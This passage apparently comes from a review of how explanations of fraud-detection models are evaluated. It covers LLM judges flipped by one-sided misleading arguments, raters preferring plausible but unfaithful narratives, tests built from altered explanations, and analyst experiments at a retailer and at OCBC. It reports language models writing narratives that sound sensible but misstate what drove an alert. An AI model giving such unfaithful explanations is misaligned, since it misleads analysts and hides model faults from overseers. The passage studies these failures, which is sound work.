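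An explanation can change a verdict even when all its evidence is genuine. In one video that Wang and colleagues studied, the speaker offers viewers a chance to win a $50 Walmart gift card if they like, subscribe and comment. The correct label is an ordinary promotion, but an argument for "scam" can quote the speaker's words about a reward in return for an action. For each test video, GPT-5.5 wrote such arguments for the wrong verdict, using only genuine quotations and frames. Wang and colleagues then counted how often these arguments made a model abandon a correct verdict.

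| Model | Correct verdicts lost after the misleading argument | After arguments from both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, untrained | 8.5% | 4.1% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, trained on labelled videos | 12.9% | 3.3% |
| GLM-4.1V 9B, untrained | 57.6% | 10.5% |

The strongest models were hard to mislead, so a bank has good reason to use one of them as a judge. Training Qwen on labelled videos made its verdicts more accurate but also easier to overturn. Presenting arguments for both sides made most of the models harder to mislead, including the much larger Qwen3-VL-235B, whose rate of being misled fell from 8.4% to 1.6%, but it didn't help Gemini or Claude. The models gave verdicts on videos and didn't score explanations, but a judge that changes its verdict in response to a one-sided argument would probably also give that argument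 a high score.

### Errors that raters can catch

An and colleagues' results give some support to the idea that relevance and coherence scores track faithfulness. The risk-diluting explanations misrepresented the detector by presenting words that had raised its score as reassuring. The raters hadn't seen the attributions, yet they scored these explanations about a point lower on most criteria. They could do so because the rubric called for a reason the message was risky, and an explanation that described the message as routine plainly didn't give one.

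Raters can catch similar contradictions in fraud narratives. A narrative that says the payment was eight times the usual amount and that this *lowered* the risk is unfaithful, and it will also seem incoherent. Narrative B's mistake about the six-year-old account is harder to notice because it is consistent with the alert. Most of the direction errors Van den Bulck and colleagues found were like B's, so readers without the attributions would probably miss them.

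Plausible explanations are often faithful too, because fraud models often rely on sensible signals. If a model has learned from good data, a large transaction and a new device probably did raise the score, and a narrative that cites them will be both plausible and faithful. Basu and Chakraborty describe four cases in which an attribution method highlighted words such as "a" instead of "gorgeous". These highlights looked wrong, and their win rate was 0% on both versions of the faithfulness test.

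Raters who have the attributions can split a narrative into single claims and check each one against them. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) assesses narratives about a medical model this way. A relevance score from such a rater would probably track faithfulness to the attributions closely, because the rater would already have done most of the faithfulness check. The bank might as well record the result of that check directly.

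### Why a faithful explanation can score badly

A rater who sees only the case and the explanation can't take the fraud model into account. Suppose two banks receive identical payments and attach narrative A to both, but one bank's model relied on the amount and the other's relied almost entirely on the hour. The rater sees the same information in both cases and gives A the same score, although A is faithful at only one bank. These scores can track faithfulness only to the extent that fraud models rely on what raters expect them to.

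*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a check on an explanation must be able to refute it. It cites earlier work on attribution methods that give the same output even after researchers replace the model's learned weights with random numbers, which means the methods can't be explaining the model. A plausibility rating fails in the same way, because it would stay the same if the fraud model were replaced but the text and label were not.

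The problem is worst when the fraud model has learned something it shouldn't have. Suppose the bank's staff added confirmed frauds to the training data by hand, using a form that set the time of each payment to 00:00, and the model learned that payments at exactly midnight are usually fraudulent. If it then flagged an honest payment made at midnight, a faithful narrative would give the time as the main reason for the alert. Most raters would find that reason irrelevant or weak. They would prefer an unfaithful narrative about the amount and the new device, even though the faithful one could lead someone to discover the fault.

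This affects comparisons between two language models. Suppose the fraud model relied on sensible features for 80 of 100 alerts and on the midnight fault for the other 20. Raters give every sensible-sounding narrative a 4 and every narrative about midnight a 2.

| Language model | Faithful narratives | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Always reports the real reasons | 100 of 100 | 3.6 |
| Always gives sensible reasons | 80 of 100 | 4.0 |

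The less faithful model gets the higher rating. Across all 200 narratives, the correlation between rating and faithfulness is −0.11. If the language models also made careless mistakes that raters could catch, the correlation might become positive, but raters would still mark down the narratives that exposed the fault.

Selecting explanations for high ratings would make this worse. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) cites Zachary Lipton's warning that optimising explanations for plausibility can hide a flawed decision process. He and Martens saw a mild version of this when they added coherence feedback to their system and got more unfaithful narratives. Sun also warns that an unfaithful explanation can obscure a model's failures and give users unjustified confidence in its output.

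Ratings also depend on whether the prediction was right. In Chen and colleagues' study, explanations of correct answers scored 0.91 out of 1 for understandability and 0.87 for accuracy, while explanations of wrong answers scored 0.74 and 0.64. An explanation of a wrong answer may seem less accurate simply because the answer is wrong. In a fraud study, the same tendency would lower the scores of faithful explanations of false alarms, so the correlation between ratings and faithfulness could change with the share of false alarms in the sample. Researchers should calculate it separately for correct and incorrect alerts.

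### A test with altered explanations

Correlations with faithfulness are hard to estimate when nearly all the explanations are faithful. If only two of 100 narratives contain an error, the result depends almost entirely on how raters score those two. Researchers can avoid this by copying narratives that match the attributions, adding one error to each copy, and asking raters which version explains the alert better.

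The changes below are to a longer version of narrative A that also mentions the account's age.

| Change | Original | Altered copy |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse one direction | The six-year-old account lowered the risk | The six-year-old account raised the risk |
| Swap two ranks | The amount raised the risk the most, followed by the new device | The new device raised the risk the most, followed by the amount |
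| Replace one feature | The merchant's country differs from the card's | The payment arrived at 03:10 |

Each altered copy contains only true facts about the payment and has almost the same length and style as the original, so raters can't choose between the two versions by looking for invented facts or clumsy writing. If they can't detect unfaithfulness, they should prefer the original about 50% of the time.

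With 100 pairs, the original would have to win at least 61 times to rule out chance at the usual 5% level. If the true win rate were 60%, researchers would need about 200 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting it. Each pair should come from a different alert, and the order of the two versions should be random.

A preference rate just above 50% means that raters miss most errors. If raters who notice the error always choose the original and the rest guess, the share who notice is $2p-1$, where $p$ is the share of choices that favour the original. If the rate were 60%, for example, 20% of raters would have noticed the error.

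Researchers should report results separately for each of the three changes, because presenting a reassuring fact as suspicious misleads an analyst much more than swapping the amount and the device. They should also include pairs in which the second version is reworded but equally faithful. If raters consistently prefer the original in those pairs too, they are probably reacting to the editing.

The choice of alerts matters even more. When the attributions match common sense, raters may prefer the original explanation because it sounds right. When the attributions are surprising, the altered copy may sound better. If raters preferred the original for 70% of ordinary alerts and 30% of surprising ones, the average for an even mix would be 50%. That would look like guessing, even though the raters were choosing the more plausible version fairly consistently. A sample of only ordinary alerts would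 suggest that they could recognise faithfulness.

Half of the raters should see only the case record and the narratives, and the other half should also see the attributions. If the first group chooses the originals 52% of the time and the second group chooses them 90% of the time, the bank would know that its raters can check faithfulness only when they see the attributions. It could run the same comparison with an LLM judge at little extra cost.

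None of the fraud studies discussed here has tested how a rater without the attributions chooses between a faithful narrative and an equally fluent one with a single wrong reason. An and colleagues came closest. They kept the evidence and changed its interpretation, but their misleading explanations argued against the detector's verdict, which made the error easier to spot. Zytek and colleagues tested narratives with known errors, but their judge had the SHAP values, and none of the narratives concerned fraud.

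## Do highly rated explanations help fraud analysts decide?

A bank that pays for explanations wants its analysts to stop more fraud, block fewer honest customers or finish sooner. Ratings can't show whether explanations help analysts do any of these things. Researchers have to compare analysts' work with and without the explanations, and they have done so in two experiments with professional fraud analysts. Both experiments tested short lists of attributions, not narratives.

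### How researchers test usefulness

In these experiments, analysts review comparable cases under three conditions: with the case data alone, with the data and the fraud score, and with the data, the score and an explanation. The second condition is needed to separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the score. The researchers already know which cases were fraudulent, so they can measure how often analysts are right and how much money their mistakes cost. They also measure how long analysts take.

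Researchers can also measure reliance on wrong predictions. *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) defines overreliance as the share of the model's wrong predictions that people accept, and underreliance as the share of its correct predictions that they reject. For fraud alerts, overreliance is the share of false alarms that analysts confirm as fraud.

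An analyst who agrees with a wrong prediction might have made the same mistake without the model, so *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) compared people's choices before and after they saw an AI suggestion. People abandoned a correct choice about a third of the time when the suggestion was wrong, and kept a wrong choice about half the time when the suggestion was right. Text explanations seemed to be the most convincing kind for people with no experience of AI, whether or not the suggestion was correct.

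### The 2021 experiment

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations on real payments to an online retailer. Three analysts who already used the retailer's fraud system approved or declined payments with fraud scores in the uncertain middle range. Each explanation listed the six largest attributions in plain words, in red if they raised the score and green if they lowered it. The attributions came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter (a method for models built from decision trees). The analysts reviewed 200 payments with the data alone, 200 with the score, and 300 with explanations from each method. About half of the payments were fraudulent.

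| Information | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Honest payments declined | Seconds per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |

The score made analysts a quarter faster, but their accuracy fell from 62% to 51%, hardly better than a coin toss. Explanations seemed to recover most of the lost accuracy, but the evidence for this is weak because analysts were not significantly more accurate with any of the three explainers than with the score alone. Even the initial drop was significant only at the lenient 10% level that the study used (p = 0.08).

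The mix of cases also exaggerates the drop. The published rates are consistent only if frauds made up 46% of the payments in the data condition and 53% in the score condition. Since the analysts approved most payments, a higher share of fraud lowers their accuracy. If half the payments in every condition had been fraudulent, accuracy would have been about 60% with the data, 53% with the score and 58% with explanations. The gain from explanations over the score condition is then about 5 points, with a margin of error of roughly 6.

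After each explained payment, the analysts rated the explanation. TreeInterpreter got the most positive answers, although accuracy with it was the lowest of the three explainers. It was also the fastest, while LIME was the slowest and least popular. The ratings seem to have followed speed more than accuracy, though the differences in accuracy between explainers could easily be due to chance.

### The 2024 experiment

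In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2024), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same retailer and the same three analysts, but made the task more like the analysts' normal work. Only 15% of the payments were fraudulent, as in the real review queue, and analysts could pass a difficult case to a senior colleague. Each condition had 500 payments. In two new conditions, analysts saw sham explanations, one with randomly chosen features and the other with irrelevant facts such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp.

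The main measure was dollar regret, the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions cost the retailer. Declining an honest payment costs 0.8 times its value, from a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing future business worth three times as much. Approving a fraud costs three times its value, to cover the refund, the lost goods, penalties and the further fraud that lax checks attract. An approved honest payment is worth four times its value, including future business. With these figures, the formula is

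$$\text{dollar regret}=\frac{0.8\times\text{honest value declined}+3\times\text{fraud value approved}}{4\times\text{total honest value}}$$

Suppose two analysts each review 100 payments of \$100, of which 15 are fraudulent. The first declines 20 honest payments and misses 5 frauds, and the second declines 5 honest payments and misses 9 frauds. The second analyst is more accurate (86% compared with 75%), but both have a dollar regret of 9.1%.

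| Information | Dollar regret | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Seconds per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 51.3 |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 67.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 65.6 |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 57.7 |
| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 56.3 |
| With irrelevant facts | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 62.2 |

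The score saved 28 seconds per payment. About 22 of those seconds came from analysts passing fewer cases to a senior colleague, each of which added ten minutes to the recorded time. Accuracy rose by almost 6 points, which is less impressive given that an analyst who approved every payment would have been right 85% of the time.

Adding explanations to the score didn't significantly change dollar regret or accuracy, but analysts were about 16 seconds slower with TreeSHAP and 14 seconds slower with TreeInterpreter. Practice can't be the cause, because the explanations came last and practice should have made the analysts faster. The unfamiliar display might account for some of the delay, especially for TreeSHAP, which analysts saw first of the three types of explanation.

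Explanations did make analysts more confident, raising the share of "I'm sure" responses by more than 10 percentage points over the score alone. With the sham explanations, confidence was about the same as with the score alone, and analysts rated the available information much lower. Analysts could clearly tell the sham explanations from the real ones, yet dollar regret was no higher with the sham ones. This is the most direct evidence from fraud analysts that an explanation can get better ratings without leading to better decisions.

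Each condition contained only about 75 frauds, too few to prove that the explanations were useless. Analysts caught 49% of frauds with the score and an average of 39% with real explanations, but the margin of error for that difference is about 13 points, so the true effect could be a serious loss or a small gain. The paper's 2022 version also reports that analysts declined fewer payments when they had explanations (p = 0.03), except when the explanations came from TreeInterpreter.

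### Why the results differ

Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute the different conclusions to their more realistic design. They also say the 2021 study found a statistically significant gain in accuracy from explanations, but Jesus and colleagues state that the gain over the score alone was not significant, so the two studies' results on that comparison differ less than Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest.

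The design changes don't fully account for the rest. In the table below, the 2021 figures use that study's error rates but assume that 15% of payments are fraudulent and that all payments have equal value, which makes them roughly comparable with the published 2024 figures. The last row shows the average for the three real explainers.

| Information | Accuracy, 2021 | Accuracy, 2024 | Dollar regret, 2021 | Dollar regret, 2024 |
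|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 77% | 77% | 11.6% | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 72% | 82% | 13.8% | 8.9% |
| With explanations | 79% | 82% | 11.9% | 10.4% |

Explanations still look helpful in 2021 and unhelpful in 2024, even with the same share of fraud and the same measure. The results differ most in the score-only condition, where analysts caught 25% of frauds in 2021 and 49% in 2024. A gap that large is unlikely to be sampling error. The payments may have been easier the second time, or the analysts may have learned to use the score better. Either way, the apparent benefit of explanations in 2021 depends on comparing them with an unusually poor result for the score alone.

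Afterwards, the analysts asked to be shown how the highlighted features related to past decisions and where to find the relevant data, rather than a list of attributions. A narrative could do some of this, so the poor results for lists don't show whether narratives would help.

### Written explanations

There is little direct evidence on prose explanations. In *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows*, Gabani (2026) surveyed 18 papers on language models in fraud detection and investigation and found only three with human or user-facing evidence. One was an experiment in which 750 people saw explanations of phishing warnings and researchers measured their clicks and trust. Another was *FIA Framework*, in which Shuster, Zloof and colleagues (2025) present an assistant that writes reports on suspected card fraud. Gabani says its evaluation covered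 the evidence and logic of 500 investigations. Gabani lists controlled tests of reviewers' decisions among the evidence still missing from the field.

Some studies measure a proxy instead of analysts' decisions. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* estimates workload from the share of alerts that its system sends for monitoring or escalation. This measures how many alerts people would have to handle, but not whether the explanations help them do it.

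*FraudShield* (2026) measured people's judgements, though its explanations were highlighted words instead of prose. The study sent out 200 questionnaires, and 97% of people recognised a scam text with highlighting, compared with 76% without it. It gives no results for genuine messages. Highlighting might make people suspicious of those too, which would lead a fraud team to block more genuine customers.

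### Quality without usefulness

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) addresses this question most directly, but it had no human participants. It used a kind of narrative that had scored between 4.0 and 4.8 out of 5 for quality in earlier work. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the narratives from SHAP values to explain forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. The same models then acted as the readers, making all 2,730 judgements in five experiments.

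| Task | Accuracy without narrative | Accuracy with narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of the forecast's error | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task, with a comparison to another week's narrative | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how the forecast changes when inputs change | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate a new error after studying five examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise forecasts based on corrupted inputs | 30.0% | 15.0% |

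None of the differences in the first four rows was statistically significant. In the last experiment, the researchers altered the past consumption figures to make them wrong for the season. The narratives accurately described the attributions for these corrupted inputs, but the models then recognised only half as many of the unreliable forecasts, because the faithful explanations made bad forecasts seem sensible. A fraud team could run a similar test with alerts caused by faulty data.

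The paper's claim about confidence has less support. In the second experiment, average confidence rose from 3.81 out of 5 without a narrative to 3.95 with the correct one and 3.90 with one written for another week. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that having text raises confidence, whatever its content. But the text from another week still had content, and its effect narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051). In the first experiment, adding a narrative to the same data didn't significantly raise confidence either.

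For fraud analysts, these results are only a warning about what to test. The models received the SHAP values in every condition shown in the table, so the prose mostly repeated information they could already read. An analyst who struggles with a table of numbers might gain more from the prose. Tests on language models also can't show whether prose saves a tired analyst time. Lukassen and colleagues suggest that fluent text may sway people even more easily than models, but acknowledge that only a study with people can establish this.

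In studies with people, explanations don't consistently raise confidence. Sun gave one group explanations of an AI system's verdict, another group explanations of its uncertainty, and a third group no explanation. Average confidence was between 5.70 and 5.78 out of 7 in all three groups. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants liked the explanations, but their confidence and their acceptance of the advice didn't change significantly. Eye tracking showed that they looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan, which suggests that they read the explanation instead of doing some of their own checking.

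The same could happen to an analyst who reads a narrative instead of opening the transaction history. But explanations can make checking easier. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes five studies in which Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations can reduce overreliance when they are easier to understand. A narrative that points to a specific transfer might therefore help more than one that just describes the customer's behaviour as unusual.

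### What happened at OCBC

OCBC has used narratives in real fraud work. Zhang and colleagues report that three analysts used the new system for a month. The analysts confirmed 89% of the alerts they reviewed as money mules, up from 61% under the old rules, while monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302. If the percentages apply to those totals, confirmed mules rose from about 129 to 269 a month and false alarms fell from about 82 to 33.

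The narratives may not have caused this large improvement, because the bank replaced its rules with a new fraud model at the same time as it added them. In tests on past cases, about 91% of the customers the model flagged were mules, so better selection of customers could account for the entire rise to 89%.

The measure is also flawed because the analysts who read the narratives decide which alerts count as confirmed. Suppose 85 of 100 alerts involve real mules and the analysts confirm all 85. If persuasive narratives lead them to also confirm four innocent customers, the rate rises from 85% to 89% and the system appears to have improved.

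The analysts' comments are better evidence about the narratives themselves. The analysts said narratives made alerts easier to sort and drew attention to "specific non-financial red flags that we may not typically monitor". They also found narratives easier to use than the SHAP charts in earlier versions of the system. But Zhang and colleagues report no review times. Attribution displays slowed the retailer's analysts by about 15 seconds, so a narrative could be faster to use than a chart but slower than the score alone.

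### A comparison that would isolate the narratives

To find out what the narratives contribute, OCBC would have to keep the fraud model fixed and change only what analysts see. It could randomly assign each alert to one of three displays: the score alone, the score with a chart, or the score with a narrative. Every analyst should use all three in mixed order, so that practice doesn't favour the display used last.

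People who haven't seen the narratives should determine the correct outcomes, using police orders and later account activity where possible. The bank should then report review time, missed mules, financial losses and the share of false alarms that analysts confirm. That last figure would show whether narratives lead analysts to accept wrong predictions, but it needs a large sample. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates, $p_1$ and $p_2$, at the usual 5% level, each display needs about

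$$n=\frac{7.84\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

false alarms. If analysts wrongly confirm 20% of false alarms with the score alone and 30% with narratives, $n$ is 290. OCBC gets about 33 false alarms a month, so comparing just two displays would take almost a year and a half.

Using closed cases would be quicker, and the bank could include extra false alarms. But analysts might become more sceptical if they noticed how many there were, so the bank should also run a smaller trial with the normal proportion of false alarms.

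To test the ratings as well, the bank could prepare two narratives for each closed case, have separate raters score them, and randomly show each analyst one of the two. If analysts decide no better with the higher-rated narratives, the bank shouldn't use ratings to choose between narratives. Some pairs could include a faithful narrative and a copy with one reason altered. This would show whether an error that raters miss also leads analysts to the wrong decision.
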